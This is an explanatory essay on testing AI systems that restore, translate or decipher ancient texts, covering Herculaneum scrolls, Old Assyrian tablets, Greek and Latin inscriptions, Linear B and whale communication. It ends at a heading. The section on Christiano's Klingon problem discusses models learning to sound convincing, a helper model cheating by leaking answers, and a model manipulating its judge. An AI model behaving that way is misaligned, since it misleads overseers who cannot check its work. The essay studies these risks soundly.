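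That option makes Herculaneum an unusually favourable case. The ink is either on the papyrus or not, and researchers can measure the same spot again with a better instrument. They have already done so in part of PHerc. 1667, where a scan with voxels of 1.1 micrometres made some previously illegible text readable. When specialists disagree about a word in Galen, such as the name of a mineral, they can look for other texts that use it, but they have no comparable instrument for checking its meaning.

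The work is also divided between a model that finds the ink and papyrologists who read the letters, and the papyrologists don't need to know machine learning. Finding ink doesn't require Greek, so developers can keep the model from inventing plausible sentences by not teaching it the language. They can't do this with a translation system, which has to know the language to work.

The second half of this arrangement still depends on a few experts. The scrolls that may be complete could contain about 1,000 to 1,600 times as many columns as PHerc. 1667, whose columns are only partly preserved. The project wants to automate the unrolling, and Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* allows at most eight hours of human input for an entire scroll. If automation succeeds, images will arrive far faster than nine papyrologists can read them, and people will have corrected the traced surfaces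 less.

A better scan also can't recover letters where the papyrus is gone. Scholars fill those gaps from context, and an AI system that helps them needs knowledge of ancient language, which the ink detectors don't use.

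## Old Assyrian tablets and Latin inscriptions: tests with known answers

A developer can test how well a model fills gaps in damaged texts by hiding a few of the surviving characters, having the model restore them, and counting how often it matches the original. The developer can test translation the same way, by withholding some translations that scholars have already made and comparing the model's output with them.

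The score is meant to help people judge how far to trust the model on texts that nobody has read. If it restores 70 percent of the hidden passages correctly, people will expect about 70 percent of its restorations of real gaps to be right. That expectation is reasonable only if the hidden passages resemble the lost ones, which they often don't.

### The Deep Past Challenge

About 4,000 years ago, merchants from the city of Assur wrote their letters, contracts and loan records on clay tablets in Old Assyrian, a dialect of Akkadian. Nearly 23,000 of these tablets survive, and half remain untranslated, according to DEV Community's *Decoding Bronze Age Paperwork*, a competitor's account of trying to translate them by machine. It attributes the backlog to a shortage of people who can read Old Assyrian, not to damage to the clay.

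That attempt was the Deep Past Challenge, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026 on Kaggle, Google's site for data science contests. Deep Past Initiative (2025), a non-profit, organised it with Kaggle and offered $50,000 in prizes. One of the non-profit's founders, Gojko Barjamovic, said that a computer able to read and translate cuneiform could master any other language or script. The competition could not test this, because its models learned from existing translations, which an undeciphered script doesn't have.

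Competitors received 1,561 texts with English translations. The texts were transliterations, in which a scholar had already identified the cuneiform signs and written them in Latin letters. One short example is "1 TÚG ša qá-tim i-tur₄-DINGIR il₅-qé", which means "Itūr-ilī has received one textile of ordinary quality." The test therefore did not cover identifying the signs. On a tablet that nobody has transliterated, mistakes in that step would add to the mistakes in translation.

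*Deep Past Challenge*, an analysis by jovyan that an AI agent mostly wrote, gives the top three scores as 43.2, 41.0 and 40.9 out of 100. The leading teams mainly used versions of ByT5, a Google model that reads text one byte at a time, so it handles unusual characters well. The difference in their results came from how they prepared their training data. Besides the official training set, the organisers had supplied text from 952 scholarly publications, but this text was full of scanning errors. The winners largely replaced the official set with about 34,000 sentence pairs extracted from scholarly books, and they checked the pairs and re-extracted bad ones several times. The runner-up collected about 60,000 pairs from 149 sources and came within 2.2 points of the winners with a single standard model.

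An automatic formula decided the ranking. Neither jovyan nor DEV Community mentions any grading by Assyriologists, the scholars who read these languages.

### What the formula rewards

The formula combined two measures of overlap with a scholar's translation, BLEU for words and chrF++ mainly for letters:

score = √(BLEU × chrF++)

Multiplying them penalises a system that does well on one and badly on the other. To illustrate this, jovyan scored two faulty translations of the sentence about Itūr-ilī. The third row below shows the same calculation for another mistake.

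| Translation | BLEU | chrF++ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality textile one received by Itūr-ilī. | 7.6 | 57.6 | 21 |
| He has received one ordinary textile | 20.8 | 49.8 | 32 |
| Itūr-ilī has delivered one textile of ordinary quality. | 66.1 | 83.2 | 74 |

The first translation is clumsy but includes every fact. The second leaves out the merchant's name and scores higher. The third reverses the transaction, a critical error in a business record, but scores by far the highest because only one word is wrong.

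darraghdog's *Evaluation and Decoding*, the third-place team's documentation, explains that the competition applied the formula to all the test sentences together. Scores for single sentences are more erratic. But however many sentences it covers, the formula gives no extra weight to names, numbers or verbs, which a historian of trade needs most. A writer on DEV Community found that general-purpose models, before any further training, wrote fluent English containing merchants, cities and goods that were not in the source.

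A historian therefore can't tell from a score of 43.2 what share of the winning translations are safe to use. Someone would have to mark a sample against the Old Assyrian, as the specialists did for Galen's Greek.

Some teams also used metrics from the formula to choose their answers. The fourth-place team had four models produce ten candidate translations of each sentence and submitted the one with the highest chrF++ agreement with the others. This tends to remove an invented name that appears in only one candidate, but not a mistake that most of them share.

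### Scores on royal inscriptions

Earlier Akkadian systems had an easier test. *Translating Akkadian to English with neural machine translation* (Gutherz, Gordin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that translated from either transliterations or cuneiform characters typed into a computer. It scored 37.5 BLEU from transliterations. The Jerusalem Post reported that it did best on sentences of up to 118 characters and that some of its output was grammatical English but wrong. The researchers proposed it as a first pass for scholars to correct.

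CSMC's *Can Artificial Intelligence Decipher Cuneiform Tablets?* (2026), an article from a manuscript research centre at the University of Hamburg, objects that most of the roughly 8,000 training texts were Assyrian royal inscriptions, which are fairly formulaic, or letters and records from the rulers' administration. More than 7,000 of the texts date from the first millennium BC, about a thousand years after the merchants of Assur. The article also gives the system a "comprehension rate" of 3.7 out of 10. This appears to be the BLEU score, so it doesn't mean the system understood 37 percent of what it translated.

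Stock phrases make a test easier because the model's training data already contains much of the answer. Jones and Mitkov (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Transformers in Translating Low-Resource Languages through Akkadian*, split about 95,600 passages into training and test sets. Their best model reached 47.8 BLEU, but they warn that many nearly identical phrases appeared in both sets and inflated the scores. For example, a king's titles may appear once in the test set and fifty times in the training set. The comparison between their models is still fair because they all had the same advantage.

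In *TabletCraft*, Wang (2026) reports 49.1 BLEU and 63.1 chrF++ on a test set of mainly royal inscriptions. That is a score of about 56 by the Deep Past formula, well above the competition winners' 43, even though Wang used one small version of ByT5 and the winners combined eleven much larger ones. The two test sets differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap is hard to explain unless royal inscriptions are easier. Wang did not test the system on Old Assyrian trade records and expects it to be less reliable on them. A museum that chose the system with the highest published BLEU to translate its merchants' letters could easily choose the wrong one.

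### Ithaca and the Greek inscriptions

Restoring a damaged inscription is a narrower task than translating one and is easier to score, because a hidden letter has only one right answer.

Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, presented Ithaca, a Google DeepMind model trained on Greek inscriptions. To test it, they hid one to ten consecutive letters in texts kept out of training. Ithaca's first suggestion was exactly right 61.8 percent of the time, and its top 20 included the right answer 78.3 percent of the time.

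Two graduate students with seven years of training in Greek history and inscriptions tried the same task. They could search the training texts for similar wording, as epigraphers (specialists in inscriptions) normally do. They got 25.3 percent right without Ithaca and 71.7 percent when they could see its 20 suggestions.

The students with the list did better than Ithaca's own first choices, so their judgment was helping. If their texts were typical, the list contained the right answer about 78 percent of the time, and the students seldom failed to recognise it. They were still wrong 28 percent of the time. The researchers could identify those mistakes because they had the original letters, but on a real gap nobody could tell the mistakes from the correct restorations.

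Assael and colleagues say that the students were not equivalent to established specialists and that the experiment was not a direct contest between historians and a machine. The results of two people doing about 25 restorations an hour are also weak evidence of what an expert could do with a week and a good library. The increase from 25 to 72 percent shows how much the list helps someone who is working quickly.

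### Aeneas and the parallels

Ithaca's successor, Aeneas, works on Latin and was trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports restoration accuracy of 73 percent for gaps of up to ten letters and 58 percent for gaps of unknown length. Both figures count a restoration as correct if the right answer is among 20 suggestions, so they are comparable with Ithaca's 78 percent, not its 62 percent, although the languages and test texts differ.

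Aeneas also retrieves parallels, which are inscriptions that resemble the damaged one in wording or context. Epigraphers have always relied on these. For example, if a broken epitaph seems to end with a formula, they look for intact epitaphs from the same region that end that way. A model's suggestion alone gives a historian little to check, but a parallel is a published inscription with a catalogue entry and perhaps a photograph. The historian can look it up and decide whether it supports the restoration.

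Twenty-three historians tested this on 60 inscriptions. They worked first alone, then with either Aeneas's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. They did best with both. Evans (2025), a historian at Macquarie University, adds in *AI for the ancient world* that the participants found the parallels useful starting points in 90 percent of cases and that their confidence in key tasks rose by 44 percent. Greater confidence helps only if it rises more for correct answers than for wrong ones, and neither account reports the two separately.

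Parallels are not a fully independent check, because the same model finds them and predicts the letters. It may retrieve inscriptions that resemble its own reading and miss those that would support another. A historian testing a restoration should also search for inscriptions that support other readings.

Evans thinks the search for parallels will speed up research and that restoration probably has the least practical value, though it may seem the most exciting feature. A machine's restoration is speculative in the same way as a scholar's, with "an equal capacity to lead the unwary to unsafe conclusions."

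### How lost text differs from hidden text

When researchers hide seven letters in the middle of an intact sentence, the surrounding text is still there. A stone that has lost its right-hand side has lost the end of every line, so each gap is next to another one. The test also covers only gaps of one to ten letters, which leaves out 17 percent of the gaps in Ithaca's data. An editor may also have misjudged how many letters are missing. The fall from 73 to 58 percent when Aeneas isn't given the length suggests how much this matters.

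Some damage is deliberate, as when a city chiselled a disgraced emperor's name out of its monuments. A test that hides letters at random would mostly hide ordinary words and the names of people who stayed in favour, so a model could score well while regularly restoring the wrong emperor where a name was erased.

It is less clear whether unread texts are harder than the ones scholars have published. Editors may have started with the best-preserved tablets and left the difficult ones. But they may have preferred lively family letters to routine receipts, leaving many easy texts for a machine. There is some evidence of a problem with Latin inscriptions, because Evans reports that Aeneas does best on material from around the period with the most evidence and the most accurate dates. Historians would probably want the most help with other material.

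A difference in the mix of texts can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model translates 90 percent of receipts correctly but only 40 percent of letters. If 80 percent of the test texts are receipts, its overall accuracy is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

If only 40 percent of the unread tablets are receipts, its accuracy on them will be:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

The model is no worse at either kind of text, yet it makes twice as many mistakes. Developers can fix this part of the problem by publishing a separate score for each kind of text. Anyone who can estimate the mix in an unread collection can then calculate the average for that collection. An Assyriologist can usually tell a receipt from a letter much faster than they can translate either.

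The Deep Past Challenge suggests that a score on one set of texts may carry over poorly to another. During the competition, teams could see their results on one part of the hidden test set, but Kaggle based the final ranking on another part. One team fell 1,412 places. Many of the roughly 2,500 teams must have had nearly equal scores, so a small change in score could move a team a long way. But a writer on DEV Community also thought that the hidden texts came from different books and translators than the training data, and found that a model that did well on familiar material stopped improving on the hidden texts.

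### Answers that were already in the training data

Models may have memorised published translations, as they possibly did with one work of Galen. The risk is greater when competitors train on every edition they can find. Teams in the Deep Past Challenge extracted translations from the *Anatolian Kültepe Texts*, a series of scholarly editions that the organisers had recommended. It is unclear whether any of the hidden test sentences came from the same books, but if some did, a model could have learned the answers.

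Competitors also trained their models to imitate the expected style. One, writing on DEV Community, gave the model similar examples from the official training set so that it would copy their wording and terminology. This is a sensible way to raise a score based on shared wording, and consistent terms help readers. But part of the improvement comes from matching the style of a particular group of translators, which won't help identify an unfamiliar commodity on an unread tablet.

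Ithaca's test had a milder form of the same problem. Assael and colleagues removed 9,441 duplicate texts and then assigned inscriptions to the test set by the last digit of their catalogue number. This is close to a random split, so related inscriptions can end up in both the training and test sets. Delphi alone has more than 1,000 inscriptions that record the freeing of slaves in highly standard language. About eight in ten of those in the dataset would have gone into training, so Ithaca could have learned their standard wording there and then been tested on it.

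That is not a flaw if the next broken stone is another such record from Delphi, because historians restore formulas from other examples of the same formula. But the average score is a poor guide to performance on an inscription from a town with six known texts.

A developer can make the test harder by keeping every inscription from one city or century out of training, so that the model has to restore them from what it learned elsewhere. The fourth-place team in the Deep Past Challenge similarly held out an entire volume of the *Anatolian Kültepe Texts* to test its own models. A split like this usually gives a lower score, which may understate how well the model does on cities that already have many published texts. Reporting this score alongside the one from a random split would give historians a rough range, with the random-split score for familiar material and the stricter one for the rest.

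Assael and colleagues held out a related group of texts when they tested Ithaca's dating. Historians had long dated certain Athenian decrees to before 446/5 BC because of the shape of one letter, the sigma. More recent work moved many of them to the 420s. They removed the disputed decrees, whose labels had the old dates, and trained Ithaca on everything else. Its predictions averaged 421 BC and were about 5 years from the new dates, while the old labels were about 27 years off.

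This is stronger evidence than the main test, because Ithaca could not have copied the answers from the labels and had no information about letter shapes. For one of the decrees, physical evidence from photo-enhancement and laser scanning in 1990 also supported moving the date from 458 to 418 BC. But most of the other "correct" dates are historians' conclusions, so the test mainly shows that the decrees' wording agrees with one side of the argument.

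### Restorations that become evidence

Historians sometimes forget the square brackets around restored letters and base an argument on a word that an editor supplied, a mistake known as "history from square brackets".

Assael and colleagues kept such restorations in Ithaca's training texts so that the model had more text to learn from. Suppose an editor in 1900 restored an official's title on a broken stone. A model trained on that edition might suggest the same title for a second stone. If another editor accepts it, a historian searching a database will find two examples of the title, although neither stone has it. A later model will learn from both. The Herculaneum ink detectors avoid such guesses because they use no knowledge of Greek, but a model can't restore missing words without learning the language.

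Assael and colleagues reply that the reasoning would be circular only if Ithaca were presented as giving a single, objectively true answer. It offers a ranked list of possibilities, and earlier scholars' restorations are themselves plausible hypotheses that experts have accepted. This fairly describes how a careful epigrapher would use the list, but it is less reassuring about what happens when an edition prints one suggestion and leaves out the other 19.

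In a demonstration on an Athenian inscription with 378 missing letters, the researchers counted Ithaca's mistakes by comparing its restoration with the one in a standard scholarly edition. Ithaca made 45 mistakes by that count, compared with 74 for its predecessor. But the stone no longer has those letters, so the test measured agreement with the editors. If the editors guessed a letter wrong, a model that recovered the original would have been marked wrong.

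Developers could measure how much this matters by training a second model only on surviving letters and comparing the two models' suggestions. A suggestion that both models make has support in the words that survive on stones. If only the first model makes it, that model may just be repeating an earlier editor, and a historian should not count it as a second opinion.

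## Translation with no bilingual reader at all

A developer can hide letters in a Latin inscription and score a model's guesses because people still read Latin. A script that nobody reads has no known answers to hide, but a proposed decipherment can still be tested fairly if its author commits to it before seeing a new text and there is evidence other than a translation of what that text is about.

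### The tripod tablet

Linear B is a Bronze Age script that palace scribes used for accounts on Crete and the Greek mainland. Most of its signs stand for syllables, and many entries also have a small picture of the goods. In June 1952 Michael Ventris, a British architect, proposed that the language was Greek.

Ventris had first arranged the signs in a grid, grouping those that seemed to share a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that certain words found only at Knossos were the names of Cretan towns, which gave him sounds for some of the signs. Chadwick (1957), in *Minoan Linear B*, stresses that Ventris had not yet identified the language when he made this guess, and that the sounds from the town names forced him to conclude it was Greek.

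The proposal depended on loose spelling rules, which *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) sets out. Scribes left out l, m, n, r and s at the end of a word or before another consonant. They used the same signs for l and r, and for k, g and kh. So *ka-ko* could spell *khalkos*, "bronze", and *pa-te* could spell *pater*, "father". With this much freedom, a determined reader might find Greek in almost anything. Emmett Bennett, an American expert on the tablets, told Ventris in July 1952 that he disliked it, and in October he expected to keep wavering.

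The archaeologist Carl Blegen had meanwhile dug up more tablets at Pylos, on the mainland. One, found in two pieces in June 1952, went to Athens in a locked box and remained illegible until the following year. In May 1953 Blegen tried Ventris's sound values on it and wrote to him, "All this seems too good to be true. Is coincidence excluded?"

The tablet was a list of pots. Greek speakers called the handles of a pot its "ears".

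| Word, using Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek | Picture beside it |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | cauldron on three legs, with the numeral 2 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared | vessel with four handles |
| *ti-ri-o-we* | three-eared | vessel with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | earless | vessel with no handles |

If the loose spelling gave each of these words a one in 20 chance of fitting its picture by luck, all four would fit about once in 160,000 tries. The 20 is only a guess, and the words share some signs, so they are not fully independent. But Ventris could not have adjusted his sign values to suit the tablet. The grammar matched too, since "tripods" has the special Greek ending for two of something. *Qe-to-ro* ("four") also resembles the Latin *quattuor* rather than the classical Greek *tetra*. Linguists had long predicted such q-like sounds in early Greek, whereas someone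 forcing the signs to match a Greek dictionary would have aimed for *tetra*.

A second find had the same effect on a smaller scale. In 1955 Chadwick found a broken piece in the storerooms of the Iraklion museum that fitted a tablet on display with pictures of horses' heads. The new piece had the missing first word of each line. Read with Ventris's sound values, these words were *i-qo* and *o-no*, "horses" and "asses". The museum's director, who had considered the decipherment unproven, began to change his mind.

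These finds confirmed the sound values, but not every translation that scholars based on them. On the tripod tablet, three jars have the label *qe-to*, which had no obvious Greek equivalent, and the descriptions of the tripods had several possible translations. Ventris and Chadwick's first translation of a chariot tablet had "fig-wood" where later scholars preferred "leather". At least 65 percent of the words complete enough to study are names, which have no meaning to check against a picture.

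### Beattie's objection

Arthur Beattie, a professor of Greek at Edinburgh who had taught Chadwick, rejected all of this. Beattie (1956), in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script*, granted for the sake of argument that the language was Greek. But he pointed out that readers could not tell whether the words that made good sense were the ones Ventris had used to work out the sounds. If they were, the fact that they made sense would prove nothing.

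Chadwick considered this a fair objection at first sight, and answered it with an English puzzle. Suppose a coded message contains two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. If someone guesses that XYZ is "god", the other words become "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd". Only those other five words are evidence for the guess. A wrong guess, such as "cat", would turn them into nonsense. Similarly, if Ventris had used the word for "swords" (*pa-ka-na*, beside a picture of a sword) to work out three signs, their values would still have to make sense in every other word that contained them. Ventris and Chadwick's 1956 book listed 630 words besides names, and the original grid had only 65 sign values.

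Beattie also thought the loose spelling could have produced the matches on the tripod tablet by chance. Critics calculated that one sign could stand for up to 70 syllables, so a three-sign word could have 70³, or 343,000, readings. Chadwick replied that many signs have far fewer readings, that the choice for one sign often rules out choices for the next, and that the result has to be a word that fits the context. He and Ventris had sent each other postcards in Linear B and understood them. This shows that loose spelling need not stop people from reading a script they know, but it isn't evidence that the sound values are right, because the two men would have understood each other just as well with wrong ones.

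Chadwick also found that Beattie's copy of the tripod tablet left out the numerals, which hid the match between the number 2 and the word endings that mean two of something.

Beattie later alleged that Ventris had seen the tablet before completing the decipherment. He was right to raise the question, since the test would have been worthless if Ventris had. But Blegen could say where the tablet had been and that it was illegible when Ventris announced his solution. Beattie then claimed that Ventris had seen and destroyed a similar tablet. No excavation record could rule this out, but there was no good evidence for it. Beattie never accepted the decipherment, as Thompson (2019) notes in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*.

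### How much text is enough

The worry about too much freedom can be put in numbers. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much coded text a codebreaker needs before only one solution is likely to fit. This amount is called the unicity distance:

unicity distance = bits in the key ÷ bits of redundancy per letter

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair up the letters, so specifying one takes 88 bits. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each letter of a message would carry 4.7 bits. English letters carry only about 1.5, because they are partly predictable from the letters around them (a q is nearly always followed by a u). The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is called the redundancy.

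Each bit of redundancy halves the number of wrong keys that still produce readable English, so each extra letter of text divides that number by about nine. The wrong keys run out at roughly:

88 ÷ 3.2 = 27.5, or about 28 letters

This is an estimate for a typical message. It also assumes that the codebreaker knows the language and the kind of cipher, and considers only one reading for each coded letter. Suppose the codebreaker can instead choose between two readings every time a letter appears, as a reader of Linear B chooses between k and g. That choice is worth one bit per letter and cancels one bit of redundancy:

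88 ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 40 letters

A choice among eight readings is worth three bits and raises the distance to 440 letters. A choice among ten is worth 3.3 bits, which is more than the redundancy, so a wrong key could produce readable English from a message of any length.

A choice made once for the whole text does much less damage than one made at every word. Having to work out which of 1,000 languages the message is in adds just 10 bits to the key, so the codebreaker needs only about three more letters of text. The test of a proposed decipherment is therefore how many new choices its author makes at each word. Linear B passes this test because the choices are more limited than the figure of 70 suggests, and because the pictures rule out many readings that the spelling alone would allow.

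### The Indus script and Linear A

The Indus civilisation flourished about 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India, and left short rows of signs on stone seals. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), a new preprint that claims to have decoded the Indus language is controversial among researchers. Arkeofili's *Okunamayan İndus Yazısının Nihayet Çözüldüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish report on the same study, also describes a heated debate. No new find has settled the debate the way Blegen's tablet settled the one over Linear B.

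Such a test is especially important for short texts. An inscription of five signs contains little redundancy, so a decipherer who can choose a new reading for each sign could make it mean many things. A seal usually has an animal on it, but the picture can help confirm a reading only if the words are about the animal, not if they are the owner's name.

Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, is also undeciphered. *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026) reports that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, believes the script records an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of biblical Hebrew. The blogger who wrote the article knows Di Mino socially. Di Mino began work in January 2026 and had his main insight on 22 May. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his claim in June. Cyrus Gordon had argued for a Semitic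 language in 1957 but did not persuade most of the field.

Di Mino had an advantage that Ventris lacked, because Linear A shares about 60 signs with Linear B and scholars can guess how those sounded. This limits the sounds a decipherer can assign, but still leaves many possible meanings. The insight came from a group of formulaic prayer inscriptions, so for the reason Beattie gave, it is only weak evidence if those prayers now make sense. A correct reading of an inscription that played no part in the work would be much better evidence.

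Such a test is fairly simple to arrange in principle. The decipherer publishes a full list of sound values and word meanings, and an archaeologist applies them to an unpublished tablet, preferably an inventory with signs for the goods. The test is harder to run on texts that are already public, because a language model may have seen all of them in training, and someone who uses one can try thousands of readings and publish the set that works best. Setting aside a few known inscriptions would then offer little protection unless the decipherer could show that neither the person nor the model had used them.

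### Fluent in English and Klingon

Ventris had pictures to check his readings against. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case with no outside check at all, but with a machine that might already know the answer. He used Klingon, the language of an alien species in *Star Trek*, as his example. The argument goes as follows:

1. People have plenty of English text and plenty of Klingon text, but no translations between them, and nobody reads both languages.
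2. Developers train a language model on all of this text, and it becomes fluent in both languages.
3. To predict Klingon that well, the model must have learned a lot about what Klingon words mean. In some sense, it knows enough to translate them.
4. Its training rewarded it only for predicting the next word. Nothing in that training taught it to explain in English what it has learned about Klingon.
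5. Developers usually teach a model a new skill by having people choose the better of two answers. Nobody can do that here, because nobody knows which explanation of a Klingon sentence is more accurate.
6. The developers therefore have no obvious way to reward the model for its best honest attempt.

Without such a reward, people would probably favour the explanation that sounds better, and the model would learn to sound convincing. Christiano wanted something more modest from it. If a word seems to refer to a small animal that most Klingons know, perhaps like a frog, the model should explain that and admit that it isn't sure.

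The third premise is the most doubtful. A model can produce fluent text in a language and still capture only roughly what the words refer to. Google's model, which learned many languages from untranslated text, could often identify a word as the name of an animal but not which animal. The honest answer would then be "some kind of animal", but the developers have no way to reward that either.

Researchers had already built systems that learn to translate without paired text, but Christiano doubted that these make full use of what a model understands. As far as he knew, none could describe its own uncertainty. A round trip through English could hide mistakes here too.

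Another option is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Suppose one claims that the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" and the other "minor success". Each sentence that contains the word provides only a little evidence, and the debaters would have to agree on what the rest of the sentence means to interpret it. They may also be unable to cite their evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the conversations that taught them what a word means.

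Hiring more experts would solve the problem for most languages. Christiano was more concerned about AI systems that discover things no person knows. If a model recommends a business plan based on an intuition nobody can examine, its users must trust it or risk losing to competitors who do.

### Christiano's helper and the objections to it

Christiano's own suggestion, which he called a vague hope, was to train a second model as a helper. A person who doesn't know Klingon reads part of a Klingon passage and predicts the next word, using the helper's explanations of the phrases so far. The helper earns a reward when the person predicts well. Once its explanations are useful, a person relies on them to judge proposed translations, and those judgements are used to train a translator.

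This resembles the tripod tablet in that the helper's explanations have to work on passages it hasn't seen. But the tablet had pictures of pots to check readings against, and the helper's explanations are tested only against more Klingon. One commenter pointed out how the helper could cheat. If the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can tell the person which word comes next, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, the person makes the right prediction without learning what the passage means.

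Christiano had anticipated a version of this problem. He noted that the plan depends on having a good way to tell which helpers are plausible, because otherwise the helper might just be a second copy of the original model. He later wrote that he had been slightly too pessimistic, and that for translation it might be good enough to use a crude rule that a helper should mostly explain what terms mean. That rule would exclude a helper that simply gives the next word, but it is less clear that it would exclude one whose definitions are wrong in ways that happen to lead to good predictions.

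Other commenters proposed alternatives:

- Two models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary, and a judge decides which is more useful for understanding a random passage. Christiano replied that it would cost too much to repeat this throughout training, and that someone with only a dictionary is a mediocre translator. The commenter also acknowledged that a model might win by manipulating the judge.
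- The model is asked to complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it means". Christiano objected that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, so it could not go beyond what people are able to work out.
- A translator turns the second half of an English text into Klingon, and a model fluent in Klingon measures how naturally it follows a translation of the first half. The commenter who suggested this did not claim that it would make a system explain itself.

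The last idea treats coherence as evidence of accuracy. Researchers who hope to translate whale communication have developed the same idea much further.

### When translation without paired text is possible

No one understands both English and sperm whale communication. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions a translator could still be learned. Their work is part of Project CETI, which studies sperm whales. They define a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both languages, would give.

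Their method considers a set of possible translators and chooses the one whose English output is most plausible overall, as judged by a language model. They give an example with Welsh, for a reader who knows some facts about what sea animals eat:

- The Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*.
- The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans).

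*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, which matches "sharks eat sharks". *Eog* is the only other word that occurs with *siarc*, so it must be salmon, which leaves *bennog* as herring. This works because the sentences in both languages describe the same food chain.

The first theorem generalises this example to random networks of facts. It guarantees that, with 99 percent probability, the chosen translator's error rate is at most a constant times:

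log n ÷ (α²d) + (1 ÷ α) × √(r log n ÷ m)

Here n is the number of concepts in English, r the number in the whale language, d the average number of facts that connect each concept to others, and m the number of whale sentences. α is the agreement between the two sets of facts, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

More recordings shrink the second part of the formula but not the first. If whales and people agree on too little, or whales have too little to talk about, some errors will remain however many recordings there are. A richer language can make up for lower agreement, but if agreement halves, each concept needs four times as many connections. The guarantee is also very loose. If half of all possible facts are true and α is one half, the full theorem, with its constants, guarantees an error rate below 10 percent only when there are about 250,000 concepts. Translation might work with far fewer.

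The second theorem drops the assumption about linguistic structure and instead assumes that a fraction α of all possible texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The correct translator never produces these, but a wrong one eventually will. Suppose 10 percent of texts are nonsense, and a translator gets 10 percent of whale texts wrong. Each text then has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a translator, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and it would take about 69,000 texts to eliminate every one with that error rate. The reasoning is the same as for the unicity distance, with the translator as the key.

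Both theorems assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, that different whale texts always have different translations, and that the language model gives every correct translation a nonzero probability. They also don't account for the computing time needed to find the best translator. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory only on artificial languages generated to fit it, some with as few as nine concepts. As predicted, richer languages were easier to translate.

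The theory assumes that lies are hard to keep up. If a translator mistakes "reef" for "ocean basin", it will eventually describe sea turtles living at the bottom of the ocean. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 assigned a two-paragraph story about a reef roughly 10,000 times the probability of a version that used "ocean basin" in the first paragraph and "reef" in the second. The ratio fell to about 1,000 when both paragraphs had the wrong word, so the consistent mistake was more plausible than the inconsistent one. Some consistent mistakes may never cause a contradiction, such as swapping the Etruscan words for four and six, which occur in similar contexts.

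The language model's standard of plausibility also comes from human writing. Whales may say true things that seem odd to people, particularly about echolocation, and a translator that replaced them with something more familiar would score higher than an accurate one. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that plausible output might be wrong, and describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

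### The shuffle test

Three years later, some of the same researchers proposed a practical test in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025). The paper's premise is that a language model can invent an entire translation that reads well. It includes three English versions of a passage in Santali, an Indian language: one about a religious text, one about a railway line in Patna, and one about children and wild animals. All three are fluent, and a reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell which is real.

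Their test makes invention harder by splitting up the source:

1. They divide a conversation into turns, or an article into paragraphs.
2. The translator translates each segment separately, without seeing the others.
3. A language model compares the translated segments in their original order with a random rearrangement, and picks the more coherent version.
4. They repeat this with ten rearrangements, presenting each pair both ways round in case the judge favours whichever comes first.

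The score is the share of comparisons in which the original order wins. If the translator invents each segment independently, no order makes more sense than another, so the score should be about 0.5. A clearly higher score means the translation preserves something from the source.

A low score is harder to interpret. If cows mostly call "I'm here. Where are you?" to one another, a perfect translation would make equal sense in any order, so it would also score 0.5.

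### Tests on Wikipedia and invented languages

The researchers needed languages with known translations to see whether the test worked. They took ten articles from each of ten small Wikipedias, had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs, and used GPT-5 as the judge. On English articles, which needed no translation, GPT-5 identified the original order 96 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-3.5. The researchers then compared the shuffle scores with scores from GPT-4, which graded each translation against the article's English version.

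They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages very different from human ones, each with its own culture, and ran the same test on single sentences.

| Correlation between shuffle and reference-based scores | Small Wikipedias | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Comparing languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. The test is therefore much better for ranking translators than for checking whether a particular translation is sound, which was also true of round-trip scores. The correlation was low partly because the English articles were not exact translations, which adds noise to the reference-based scores.

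These results are encouraging, but they come from at most 15 translators and ten languages at a time. OpenAI models did all the translating and judging, and one of them also invented the languages, so they may share blind spots. The English articles may have been in GPT-5's training data, which could have helped it recognise the original order. For the invented languages, the translators received a full description of the language and culture, which nobody has for whales.

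The translators also differed mainly in comprehension. A stronger model follows an article better, so its translation is both more coherent and more accurate. The experiments did not include a translator that was coherent but consistently wrong, which is the kind the test would have to catch if nobody could read the source.

### What a coherent false translation would score

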